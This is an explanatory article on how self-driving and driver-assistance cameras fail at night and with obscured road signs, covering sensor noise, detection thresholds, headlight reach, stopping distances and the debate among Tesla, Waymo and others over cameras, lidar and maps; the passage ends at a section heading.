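# Failures of self-driving car vision in low light and with partly covered road signs

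## How a car's cameras read the road, and what darkness or a covered sign takes away

Many new cars can steer or brake by themselves, relying largely on cameras. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found evidence of sign-reading windscreen cameras at 13 or more of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. Neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from labelled examples, turn the camera images into a list of objects, signs and free road. The sensors and this software make up the car's perception system. It makes more mistakes in low light (darkness, dusk, dawn or weak street lighting) and under partial occlusion, when leaves, snow, dirt or a sticker hide part of a road sign.

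The consequences of a vision error depend on who is driving. Driver assistance steers or brakes while a human supervises and remains responsible. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot and pedestrian automatic emergency braking (pedestrian AEB), which brakes when it detects a person in the car's path. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, added pedestrian AEB to the standards for light vehicles. If the camera misses the pedestrian, the driver has to brake. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving without human supervision, but only within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, light and weather its makers designed it for). Nobody on board has the job of catching its errors, so the system itself has to slow down or stop.

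Drivers are a weaker backup for driver-assistance systems at night than they might seem, because they rely on the same headlights to see the same dark road. In tests for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring federation AAA, cars avoided a dummy pedestrian at night 60% of the time, up from 0% in 2019, though results varied a lot by model. AAA still advised that "drivers should remain alert and not rely on this technology", according to WLAQ's *AAA Study*.

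### One image, from the sensor to the brakes

A car is travelling at 40 mph on an unlit road, with a pedestrian in dark clothes ahead and a speed limit sign a little further on. The pedestrian's clothes absorb most of the light from the headlights, and a little comes back through the windscreen to the camera. The sensor collects this light for a fraction of a second, called the exposure. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs the image more. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) filmed German road signs at 25 frames a second, which limits each exposure to 40 milliseconds. At 40 mph, the car travels about 0.7 m in that time.

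Each point on a typical colour sensor records only one colour, because a mosaic of tiny filters covers the sensor. Software fills in the missing colours and adjusts brightness and contrast, but it is limited by the camera's dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest light that the camera can record in one image. Oncoming headlights can turn part of the picture pure white while the pedestrian beside them stays almost black, and later processing cannot recover detail that the sensor did not record.

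Next, a neural network called a detector finds objects in the image and labels them. In *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from classification, in which a network gives one label to a whole picture. A detector puts a box around every object of interest and labels each box. Some detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify them. Others do both in a single pass, which is faster but reputedly somewhat less accurate.

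Every box comes with a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the software discards any box that scores below the confidence threshold. A pedestrian might score 0.9 by day but 0.4 under low beams. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would discard the nighttime box and the car would drive on as if the road were empty. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the box, but it would also let through more shadows, bins and reflections, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow risks being hit from behind. Engineers have to balance missed pedestrians against needless braking. Darkness makes this harder because it tends to lower the scores of real pedestrians into the same range as those of clutter.

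Tracking software links the surviving boxes from frame to frame, bridges short gaps in detection, and estimates how each object is moving. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary tracking usually keeps an object in memory for less than 3 seconds, though many commercial sign readers also use spatial memorization, which keeps a sign in memory until the car has passed the place where it applies. Trackers commonly wait for several detections before reporting a new object, to guard against false alarms. Waiting five frames at 25 frames a second takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 40 mph travels 3.6 m. The wait is longer if the detections flicker.

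The planner, which sets the car's path and speed, usually works from the resulting list and doesn't use the picture itself. Emergency braking depends mainly on time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. The system warns the driver when this time gets short enough and brakes if it gets shorter still.

A weak or partial image can make the system miss an object, mislabel it or detect it late. The system misses an object when its score falls below the threshold. A wrong label can be worse than a miss, for example if a 30 limit is read as an 80. Most of the methods that Stallkamp and colleagues tested tended to confuse speed limit signs with one another, getting the shape right and the number wrong. Every method also did worst on the smallest images, which mostly show signs that are still far away. If darkness or blur removes some of the detail as well,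 the car has to get closer before it can recognise the sign or the pedestrian, which leaves it less road in which to react.

Researchers compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100. A detector's box counts as correct if its label matches the human annotator's and it overlaps the annotator's box enough. Usually, the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size just meet this requirement if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it found. If a street scene holds 100 signs and the detector draws 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, precision is 89% and recall is 80%. Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall over all thresholds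 gives a curve for each kind of object. The area under the curve is the average precision for that kind, and mAP is the mean over all kinds.

Mean average precision (mAP) is useful for ranking detectors but less suited to judging how safely a car drives. A car runs its detector at one confidence threshold, while mAP combines results across all thresholds. mAP also counts a pedestrian missed at 15 m the same as one missed at 100 m. For these reasons, nobody can convert a ten-point drop in mAP at night directly into a number of people hit.

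### Too dark, or partly missing

In the dark, the whole pedestrian is in view, but the image has too little contrast between their coat and the background, or too much between the coat and oncoming headlights. In principle, more light helps. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards a dummy on a crossing. With the dummy in black and no street lighting, a 2023 Honda CR-V did not slow with its low beams on and slowed by 40% with its high beams on. A 2023 Subaru Forester stopped in time with either, so stopping in the dark from that speed was evidently possible. How much of the Honda's trouble came from sensor noise and how much from a domain gap, the loss of accuracy on images unlike the training images, is a separate question.

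Snow on a speed limit sign can hide the digit that distinguishes 30 from 80 even in full sunlight, and brighter headlights or better sensors won't recover it. Another viewpoint can help, because a branch in front of a sign blocks different parts of it as the car approaches. A map or a memory of an earlier frame can help too. The type of sign also matters. A stop sign is still an octagon when mud covers most of the lettering, but speed limit signs share one round shape and differ only in their digits, so a small patch over a digit can hide the limit.

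Darkness and a partial covering can affect the same sign. Signs reflect headlight beams straight back towards the car, so a sign may be the brightest part of a dark image, and overexposure can hide a digit as completely as mud does.

### How far the headlights reach

Lux measures the light that falls on a surface. A full moon on a cloudless night gives about 1 lux, according to *Headlights*, a description of headlight tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. IIHS (2021) puts the end of twilight at about 3 lux and an office hallway at about 80. American federal guidance recommends 20 lux at pedestrian crossings. Daylight is far brighter. *Investigating the Daytime Visibility Requirements of Pavement Marking* found that the least favourable daytime light for reading road markings was 2,000 to 3,000 lux, roughly a thousand times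 what a road gets at the end of twilight.

IIHS defines a headlight's reach as the distance at which it still delivers 5 lux at 25 cm above the road, around shin height. IIHS's *Rationale and Supporting Work for Headlight Test and Rating Protocol* (2015) explains that researchers most often take 3 lux as enough to make out low-contrast objects, but that IIHS chose 5 lux because it is easier to measure and leaves a margin. Whether anyone notices an object also depends on its size, its contrast with the background and how much light it reflects.

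Light from a headlamp falls to about a quarter of its intensity each time the distance doubles. Low beams are also cut off at the top to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, so small errors in aim matter a great deal. IIHS calculated that tilting a typical headlamp down by a quarter of a degree puts this cutoff below a sensor 25 cm above the road at every distance beyond 100 m.

Low beams on the headlights IIHS had tested by 2021 reached from 38 m to 140 m, averaging a little over 60 m. IIHS's *2026 Toyota Tacoma* reports that on a straight road the truck's low beams reach 95 m along the right edge but only 56 m along the left, while its high beams reach about 139 m on both sides. The shorter reach on the left matters because pedestrians in night crashes more often come from that side. High beams would solve much of this, but in a study described in Brumbelow's *Headlights*, only 18% of drivers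 with the road to themselves had them on.

How much reach does a car need? Its stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes bite plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = v·t + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a car at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) travels 9 m during the delay and 23 m while braking, about 32 m in all. At 60 mph (26.8 m/s) it travels 13 m and then 51 m, about 65 m in all, so a 50% increase in speed roughly doubles the distance. A human driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react, a common assumption in road design, would need about 68 m at 40 mph and 118 m at 60 mph.

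Dark clothing becomes visible only well inside the lit distances, so a car has less room to stop than those distances suggest. Compared with them, the 32 m needed to stop from 40 mph looks comfortable and the 65 m needed from 60 mph looks marginal. Visual Expert, a website on human vision, cites an experiment in which the average driver saw dark-clothed pedestrians just to the right of the car at 150 feet (46 m), and 90% of drivers saw them at between 15 m and 76 m. A car that detects the pedestrian at 46 m stops from 40 mph with 14 m to spare, but from 60 mph it hits the pedestrian at about 37 mph. If it detects the pedestrian at 15 m, even a car doing 40 mph is still moving at 34 mph on impact, because it covers most of the gap during the half-second delay before braking.

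In *Limitations in Drivers' Ability to Recognize Pedestrians at Night* (Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry, 2005), 20 people drove round a closed circuit and responded when they recognised a pedestrian. With low beams and glare, they recognised 5% of pedestrians dressed in black. With low beams and no glare, the older drivers' average recognition distance for black clothing was 0.0 m. *Vehicle Lighting to Enhance Pedestrian Visibility* (2006) reports that above 40 mph, most drivers cannot see dark obstacles in time to stop. It adds that a car can avoid a crossing pedestrian without stopping if it slows enough for the person to clear its path.

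The results of these studies differ partly because of what the drivers expected. *Comparing a Timed Exposure Methodology to the Nighttime Recognition Responses* describes an experiment with reflective balls hung in the road. All the drivers who knew about the ball identified it, at an average distance of 193 m, while more than 70% of those who did not know about it failed to respond.

These distances are all for human eyes, and a camera may do better or worse. The nearest thing to a measurement for cars comes from *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 5,894 test runs with 212 vehicles. According to its model, the average pedestrian automatic emergency braking system can brake in time to avoid the dummy from speeds below 67 km/h (42 mph) by day or with high beams at night, but only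 from below 49 km/h (30 mph) with low beams at night.

The formula above gives a stopping distance of only 20 m from 49 km/h (30 mph), far less than the reach of average low beams, so headlight range does not explain why these systems fall short at that speed. Some of the shortfall also occurs by day, and probably reflects designs that brake late to avoid false alarms. The further loss on low beams appears at distances where some light does reach the dummy, which suggests that it arises later in the process, when software has to make a confident detection from a dim image.

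### The 2011 German sign benchmark

In 2011, software labelled road signs more accurately than people in a competition that Stallkamp and colleagues ran at a neural network conference. The competition used 51,840 images of German signs in 43 classes. The winning entry, a committee of neural networks from the research team IDSIA, labelled 99.46% of the test images correctly, while the 32 people who took the same test averaged 98.84%. The organisers then chose the best of eight further candidates to label all 12,630 test images, and that person scored 99.22%.

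The result was valid, but only for a narrow task. Every image contained exactly one sign, already cut out of the video frame. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification (2012)*, the winning team's own account, describes cropping each image to the sign's box and resizing it to 48 by 48 pixels. The network was a classifier, so it never had to find a sign, which a car needs a detector to do. All 43 of its possible outputs were signs, so it could not report that an image contained none.

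The footage also left out difficult conditions. It all came from about 10 hours of daytime driving, and the organisers discarded any sign that appeared in fewer than 30 images, which at 25 frames a second means any sign in view for less than about 1.2 seconds. They had good statistical reasons for this rule, but it would have removed signs that a lorry or a hedge hid until the last moment. The human score also calls for some caution, since people do not normally read signs from tiny, blurred clips without the road around them.

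A single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the winning network's 68 or so errors, in frames so overexposed that the sign's yellow centre had mostly vanished. A few other errors came from reflections and graffiti across the sign. People found these images easy. Bad light and partial occlusion therefore caused some of the network's mistakes even by day, with the sign already located.

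Later work raised the best score on the benchmark's public leaderboard, run by the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, to 99.71%. Houben and colleagues (2013) introduced a far smaller benchmark, with 900 frames, for the half of the task the first had left out, which was finding signs in whole camera images. *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), a survey of research vehicles, concluded that little could be said about what the cars themselves were using.

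## Three views of how to make the cars safe

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, stop taking rides at 11 pm. They stopped at 10 pm until October 2026, when Tesla added an hour and its chief executive, Elon Musk, explained why they don't run later. According to Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, the main problem was pets that are hard to see. "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark," Musk wrote.

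Musk wants better cameras and better-trained software. Lambert thinks the answer is lidar, which measures distance by timing its own laser pulses, along with radar, which uses radio waves. Others want the car to depend less on what it can see at that moment. In their view, it is already right for a robotaxi to stop running at 11 pm. These views can overlap. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, argues for extra sensors and detailed maps, while Tesla argues against both.

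### Cameras are enough

Tesla once fitted its cars with a forward-facing radar alongside the cameras. The news site Electrek reported at the time that Tesla left the radar out of Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America from May 2021. In 2022 Tesla began to remove the ultrasonic sensors too (Electrek, 2022). Electrek (2025) wrote that some of Tesla's engineers had reportedly tried to talk Musk out of dropping radar. Krisher (2021) reported that Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status from the cars without radar, and that IIHS planned to withdraw its own top award. Tesla went ahead anyway, and its driver assistance and robotaxis now rely on cameras.

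The other big maker on this side is XPeng, in China. It was among the first companies to put lidar in a mass-produced car, in 2021, and has since dropped it. In *Xpeng sticks with cameras, rejects LiDAR return reports*, Burnett called XPeng the only major carmaker besides Tesla to attempt autonomy with cameras alone. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *小鹏Robotaxi再放大招！终端市场定制车型YOYO01官宣* (2026) that on 25 November 2026 XPeng announced robotaxi rides with nobody at the wheel, in cars that need neither lidar nor high-definition maps. According to EVMagz, XPeng rejects lidar partly because extending its range may take more laser power than safety standards allow, and because rain and fog fill the signal with noise. XPeng also argues that earlier cars lacked the computing power to make good use of video, and that newer ones have it.

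Volvo has also dropped lidar from the 2026 EX90 and ES90, but mainly for business reasons. It wanted to limit its supply chain risk after ending its relationship with the lidar maker Luminar, according to EV Powered's *Volvo drops LiDAR tech from all-electric EX90 and ES90 for 2026*. Volvo also said its cars can be very safe "with or without a LiDAR" (AutoBuzz, *No more LiDAR sensors for Volvo EX90, ES90, and Polestar 3*, 2025), but this is a weaker claim than Tesla's because Volvo was talking about driver assistance.

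The case for cameras starts from the fact that people drive by sight. On an April 2025 investor call, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, Musk compared the car's cameras and digital neural network with a person's eyes and biological one, and said "the same strengths and weaknesses will be present". By that logic, dark roads will be hard for the car too. But a car that sees no better than a person could still be much safer, because people also crash when they are tired or distracted. On the same call, Musk described drivers texting and putting on make-up at 80 mph. A computer does not get distracted like this, and its cameras cover every direction at once.

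Lane paint, traffic lights and the numbers on speed limit signs were designed for human eyes and convey information in visible light, so any self-driving car needs cameras good enough to read them. Tesla concluded that it should copy human vision as closely as possible and, as Electrek put it, "not let the radar data pollute the system".

Musk argued in an August 2025 post, quoted by Electrek, that extra sensors can make a car less safe because of "sensor contention": "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Two simple rules for handling disagreements each reduce one kind of error but increase another. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera and a radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100, each raise one false alarm per 1,000 miles, and make their mistakes independently. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects a pedestrian, it misses only 1 in 10,000 but brakes needlessly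 about twice as often as with one sensor. If it brakes only when both detect one, false alarms almost disappear, but it misses nearly 2 in 100.

Musk added that this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. That was wrong, as Futurism pointed out. Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel and no paying customers. By February 2026, Waymo (2026) was counting "an expanding network of freeways" in its driverless mileage.

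Tesla's other big argument is data. Millions of cars together often meet scenes that any one car rarely would, such as a stop sign under snow. In a post that appears in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla said its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day. Most of that driving is dull, and in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, explained how the team sifts it. Triggers and small neural networks pick out unusual scenes, and the team also looks for moments when the model's prediction was wrong. It then trains the driving software on those scenes, which would be very hard to stage on a test track.

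Elluswamy also described a software change relevant to dim images. Tesla now trains a single network that takes in video and outputs steering and braking, instead of having a detector pass a list of objects to a planner. Elluswamy objects that such a list loses information, including how uncertain each detection was. In principle, a single network can slow the car a little for a shape that might be a person without first classifying it.

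Musk made his most specific claim about darkness on the 2025 call, when an analyst asked how Tesla's cameras would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. He replied that Tesla uses "direct photon count" and bypasses the image signal processor, which normally turns raw sensor readings into a picture. He said this lets a car drive almost straight at the sun and see in "what appears to be the blackest of night".

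Each pixel in an ordinary camera sensor builds up electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, and a converter turns the charge into a number, so the sensor does not literally count photons. Musk probably meant that Tesla feeds these numbers straight to the neural network. That could help, because a processor that makes pictures for people discards some detail. For example, if the raw numbers run from 0 to 4,095, a pedestrian's coat might read 42 and the road behind it 46. If the processor squeezes the numbers evenly into the 256 levels of a standard picture, both readings land on the same level and the coat can't be distinguished from the road. Real processors usually preserve more detail in dark tones than this, so the gain from using raw numbers would be smaller. And if random sensor noise shifts each reading by 5 or 10, the coat would be hard to find in the raw numbers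 too.

Little else about the technique is public. Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on it in July 2025, including data from low-visibility situations. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla argued that releasing the presentation would cause it substantial competitive harm. A year later, NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description, test results, and a list of the hardware and software versions in which the technique was active. The request was part of an investigation into how Tesla's driver assistance performs in glare, fog and dust. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

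Musk and Elluswamy did not discuss covered signs in these talks, but their reasoning also applies to such signs. People cope with a snow-covered speed limit sign by noticing what kind of road they are on and how fast everyone else is going. A network trained on enough such roads might learn to do the same.

Cost is also part of the argument, because a safety system protects people only if cars have it. Musk said a Tesla probably costs a fifth to a quarter of what a Waymo does. According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, robotaxi companies would eventually need millions of vehicles for the American ride-hailing market alone. The price of each vehicle therefore affects how soon people benefit.

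### A safe car needs more than cameras

Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), "Cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough." Its robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar.

In China, lidar has spread mainly through privately bought cars, most of which offer driver assistance. XPeng's chairman has suggested that the industry no longer needs it, but carmakers there installed 2.756 million main lidars in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Is LiDAR No Longer Necessary in the Automotive Sector?*. Some cheaper models are getting lidar too. Lower-priced versions of the Aito M7 used to rely on cameras alone, but the 2025 model has a Huawei unit behind the windscreen that combines a camera with a lidar. According to TechInsights' *Summary* (2026), this improves obstacle detection in low light. Demand is weaker outside China. TechInsights expected Chinese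 suppliers to make 83% of the world's high-resolution car lidars in 2025, and noted that Luminar and Mobileye had left lidar programmes.

Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) covers a talk in which Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, set out the technical case. He accepts Musk's starting point that "Humans of course can drive with just eyes," and he called cameras a very reasonable choice for driver assistance, or for a car that only has to match a human driver. He objects to relying on them in an unsupervised car that has to be far safer than a human driver. In such a car, he said, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

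Dolgov thinks of reliability as a series of steps, from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99% and so on, each taking roughly ten times more effort than the last. The later steps matter when many cars are on the road. If 3,000 robotaxis each met one person in their path on a dark road every night, cars that detected 99.9% of these people in time would miss three a night, while cars that detected 99.9999% would miss about one a year. Dolgov fears that a company will pick the technology that improves fastest on the early steps, because it makes the best demonstration, and then find that it levels off well before the car is safe enough.

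Gains from more training might level off because training can improve how a network reads an image but can't add light to it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". Lidar emits its own light. Waymo (2021) claimed that its lidar could measure objects up to 300 m away in any lighting and pick out a pedestrian a city block away on a moonless night. Dolgov gave the example of children chasing dogs across a pitch-black street, where the camera image was close to useless and the lidar image was clear. Waymo picked these cases itself, so they show that such situations happen but not how often.

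Different sensors also tend to fail for different reasons, so one can detect what another misses. A car with only cameras lacks this protection, which made Tesla's choice controversial from the start, as IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* explained. In the invented example above, the camera and radar together missed only 1 pedestrian in 10,000 because their mistakes were independent. If they had always missed the same pedestrians, the second sensor would have added nothing. Lidar is useful in darkness, which can make a camera fail but doesn't affect a laser pulse. It helps less in heavy snow, which can interfere with both.

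Musk asked which sensor wins when they disagree. Waymo's reply, in effect, is that its software combines their data instead of choosing one sensor. Dolgov said the sensors are "not backups to each other". Each one has its own encoder, a part of the network that condenses raw measurements, and the software merges the results into a single view of the scene. A network built like this can learn that a black patch in a night image is weak evidence of an empty road, and that a solid shape in the lidar data at the same spot is strong evidence of an obstacle. Thirumalai said that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three sensors together than with one or more left out, but he gave no figures.

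Lidar and radar measure distance directly, whereas a camera system has to estimate it from cues such as size, position and movement in the image, which get poorer in the dark. An estimate that puts a pedestrian 20% too far away also makes the time to collision look 20% longer than it is, so the car brakes late. Direct measurement also helps with unfamiliar objects. A camera-based detector has to distinguish a grey kitten from grey tarmac, but a lidar pulse can return from a small solid object on the road whatever its colour, even if the software was never trained to recognise it.

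Price used to be the standard objection to this approach. Waymo is on its sixth generation of hardware, and Dolgov said that each generation had cut the cost drastically. He said that anyone who rejects lidar because of its current cost is relying on "a number that has a fairly short shelf life". Waymo attributes part of the fall to the growing number of ordinary cars with lidar. Electrek had heard that a complete Waymo car would soon cost around $60,000, perhaps $20,000 more than a camera-only rival, a much smaller gap than Musk described.

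Supporters can also point to Waymo's record. According to Electrek, the company's figures show 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. But Waymo's cars also use detailed maps and keep to chosen areas, so it's unclear from this figure how much of the safety comes from the sensors.

Extra sensors do much less for covered signs. Waymo itself relies on cameras to read signs. When Dolgov talked about blocked views, he meant objects on the car. A Waymo caught a tree branch that its wipers could not shake off, and it used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Those sensors can't compensate in the same way when a branch covers a sign, because the lettering is hidden from every sensor on the car.

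### Rely less on what the car can see

The speed limit on a road stays the same when snow covers the sign, so a car that has the limit stored doesn't need to read the sign. No common sensor could read a covered sign anyway. Laser pulses bounce off the snow or leaves. Some radar waves get through and reflect off the metal plate, but the reflection doesn't show the digits. A thermal camera records heat, and the digits are usually about as warm as the rest of the sign.

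Companies that sell map data, such as HERE and TomTom, have a commercial interest in this view. Road authorities have long applied a version of it for human drivers by lighting crossings and cutting back hedges. European Union rules also allow for this approach. Since July 2024, every new car there has needed a system that helps the driver keep to the speed limit, and the maker may use a camera, stored map data or both.

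Waymo is the best-known advocate of maps among companies that build driverless cars. It treats its high-definition maps, which record streets in fine detail, as another input alongside the sensors. Waymo compares the maps to a memory and calls them "incredibly helpful in poor visibility". It says they also let the computer focus on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Thirumalai told Axios that better AI cannot make up for a missing map or a missing sensor.

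A map lets cars use information collected in good conditions. A survey car can photograph a sign on a clear summer morning, just after the hedge in front of it has been trimmed, and every car that passes on a winter night can use the result. If many cars report what they read, one car's bad view hardly matters. Spatial memorization similarly uses the car's own earlier readings.

The usual complaint about high-precision maps is that roads change. On the 2025 call, Musk objected to "high precision maps of a particular neighborhood" because the neighbourhood often changes "and then the car stops working". A colleague said a method based on such maps would have needed many years to work in China, where Tesla's driver assistance had adapted with very little local data. Waymo answers that it updates its maps continuously.

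Musk's complaint applies less to a stored speed limit, which is a single number for a stretch of road and far easier to maintain than a detailed model of a street. But a stored limit still goes out of date. If mud covers the temporary sign at roadworks that nobody has reported to the map supplier, the car will use the old limit.

Maps can't show a car where a pedestrian or a kitten is, because both move. The proposal for these cases is to improve the road itself. A street lamp over a crossing helps every car that passes, including a 20-year-old one with no cameras, and it helps the person supervising a driver-assistance system. A better detector helps only when someone has bought a car that has it. But a public authority has to pay for the lamp, and nobody is going to light every country road.

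The remaining option is a narrower operational design domain, where lower speeds can make up for poor sight. With the same half-second delay and hard braking as before, the stopping distance formula gives a maximum safe speed of just under 50 mph for a car that detects a person in dark clothing at 46 m, and about 25 mph for one that detects them at only 15 m.

Robotaxi companies already accept limits of this kind, including the ones that prefer cameras. Tesla's robotaxis drive at low speeds in small areas of Texas and stop running at 11 pm, according to Electrek. XPeng's cars must stay within approved operating conditions, 凤凰网 reported. Driver assistance is harder to restrict, because people who buy a car expect to use it late at night and in the rain. In another of the posts that NHTSA asked Tesla about, Musk wrote that the company's driver assistance "can operate in all conditions".

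Keeping automated cars off dark roads makes those cars safer, but whether it makes a journey safer depends on how the person travels instead. Someone who can't get a robotaxi at midnight may drive home tired, with only low beams to see by.

### Where the disagreement turns on facts

Some of this argument is about money and responsibility, such as how much a car should cost or who should pay to keep signs clear. Much of it depends on things that researchers can measure:

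- Does a dark image still contain the pedestrian? If it does, and the network misreads it, then Tesla's training data and raw sensor readings could fix a lot. If too little light reached the sensor, Thirumalai is right that software can't do much.
- How much of a sign has to be visible for a network to read it? If a network can manage with half a digit, most leaves and dirt will not matter.
- Does a missed sign change what the car does? The car may have read the sign in an earlier frame, or have the limit stored. That raises the further question of how often stored limits are wrong, compared with how often cameras misread signs.
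- Do lidar, radar and thermal cameras find more people at night in actual tests, and do they fail at different times from ordinary cameras? Musk's objection also needs a number, namely how often disagreement between sensors makes a car brake for nothing or fail to brake.
- Can a car tell that it cannot see? A driver-assistance system that relies on cameras has to warn its driver in time. A car with several sensors has to know which one to discount, and a car with a limited domain has to notice when conditions have moved outside it.
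- How many people do these failures hurt? If nearly all the harm comes from pedestrians in the dark, stored speed limits will prevent little of it, and the choice is mostly between better cameras, other sensors, street lighting and lower speeds.

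## Does a night image lack the information, or does the network misread it?

Both happen, but misreading is the bigger problem for objects that a person can still make out. Training on night images recovers more than half of the accuracy that detectors lose after dark, with no extra light. But if someone in a dark coat is at the far edge of the headlights, the camera may collect too little light for any software to detect them. The standard benchmarks hardly test that case.

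### How few photons are too few

Light reaches a camera as photons, which arrive at random. A pixel that collects 100 photons on average might collect 92 in one frame and 109 in the next. This scatter, called shot noise, is about the square root of the number of photons. The electronics add an error of their own, called read noise, when they measure the charge that the photons release. The signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel is then

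SNR = N / √(N + r²)

where N is the number of photons collected and r is the read noise. With a read noise of 3, a daylight pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a ratio of about 100, so its brightness is typically off by 1%. A night pixel that collects 25 photons has a ratio of about 4.3 and is typically off by nearly a quarter. Real sensors have other faults too. *RAWild* (2026), on detecting objects in raw sensor data, mentions row noise, which shifts a whole line of pixels together, and quantisation noise, which comes from rounding.

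A coat only slightly darker than the wall behind it can be detectable despite an error of nearly a quarter in each pixel, because a pedestrian covers many pixels. Suppose each wall pixel collects 25 photons and each coat pixel 20. The difference is 5 and the noise in that difference is about 8, so comparing a single pair of pixels is almost useless. If the coat covers 300 pixels, averaging over them cuts the noise by a factor of 17, and the difference is then 11 times the noise. A neural network can learn to do this kind of averaging, so a person may still be detectable in a very grainy image.

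If the pedestrian and the wall are twice as far away, the headlights deliver about a quarter of the light, so the counts drop to about 6 and 5, and the coat covers only 75 pixels. The difference is then only twice the noise. A picture has thousands of places where a pedestrian might be, and differences of that size will appear by chance in many of them. In this example, doubling the distance makes an obvious pedestrian nearly undetectable, however well the network is trained.

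Quadrupling the exposure raises the night pixel's signal-to-noise ratio from 4.3 to 9.6, but it also adds blur, which affects signs more than pedestrians. In a 40-millisecond exposure from a camera with a 41-degree view and an image 2,448 pixels wide, a pedestrian crossing at walking pace 20 m ahead smears across about 9 pixels. This does little harm to a figure some 80 pixels wide. A speed limit sign at the same distance, 3 m to the side of a car doing 40 mph, smears across about 18 pixels. If the strokes of its digits are 5 cm wide, they cover only 8 pixels each, so the longer exposure could make the speed limit unreadable even as it helps the camera pick out the pedestrian.

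Oncoming headlights also degrade the parts of the image they don't turn white, because the lens and windscreen scatter some of their light across the whole picture. If this adds 1,000 photons to every pixel in the first example, the coat is still 5 photons darker than the wall, but random variation in the added light reduces the difference over 300 pixels from 11 times the noise to about 2 times. Software can subtract the average amount of added light but can't remove this variation.

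Dynamic range sets another limit. A pixel that fills up at 10,000 photons and has a read noise of 3 can cover a brightness range of about 3,300 to 1, but a headlamp can easily be 100,000 times as bright as a dark coat. Some sensors cover a wider range by combining long and short exposures. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) uses ROD, a set of driving images from a Sony sensor that records 24 bits per pixel, which allows 16.8 million brightness levels instead of the ordinary 256. The public version of ROD is unusual in having more night scenes (12,036) than day scenes (4,053).

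### Does the camera's own processing lose the pedestrian?

The camera's image signal processor fills in colours, adjusts brightness, and usually removes noise and compresses the picture. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing noise can also erase fine structure, especially in dark areas and near overexposed ones. *Dark-ISP* (2025) adds that processed images lose bit depth and pick up extra noise, which does the most harm in low light.

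Tesla says that it bypasses this processor. If the processor discards information needed to detect a pedestrian at night, a network that works from raw data should improve a lot in the dark and little by day. The ILLRAW experiments compared raw and processed images using AODRaw, a set of 7,785 raw photographs taken in daylight, low light, rain and fog. Cascade R-CNN, a standard detector, scored 21.0 mAP in normal light and 16.1 in low light when trained on processed images. When trained on raw data, it scored 20.6 and 16.7, which is practically no change.

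ILLRAW puts a small network in front of the detector. This network estimates how bright each part of the scene is. It extracts one set of features guided by the green pixels, which hold more detail in dark areas, and another guided by the red and blue pixels, which are slower to saturate in bright areas. It then blends the two sets according to the local brightness. This raised the low-light score to 20.9, about what the detector scored on processed images in normal light.

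But the normal-light score rose even more, to 26.7, so the gap between the two grew from 4.9 points to 5.8. A second detector, Deformable DETR, also improved in both conditions, and its gap grew from 3.1 points to 5.3. The ordinary processor evidently discards useful information by day as well as at night. Raw data may make Tesla's detectors better in general, but these results give no reason to expect a larger gain in the dark.

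Raw data seemed to help more on PascalRAW, a set of photographs that researchers had darkened artificially. ILLRAW lost 4.0 points between the normal and dark versions, while a detector trained directly on raw data lost 7.4. Artificial darkening is a weaker test, though, because it cannot add the headlights, street lamps and shadows of a real night.

### Networks that learned in daylight

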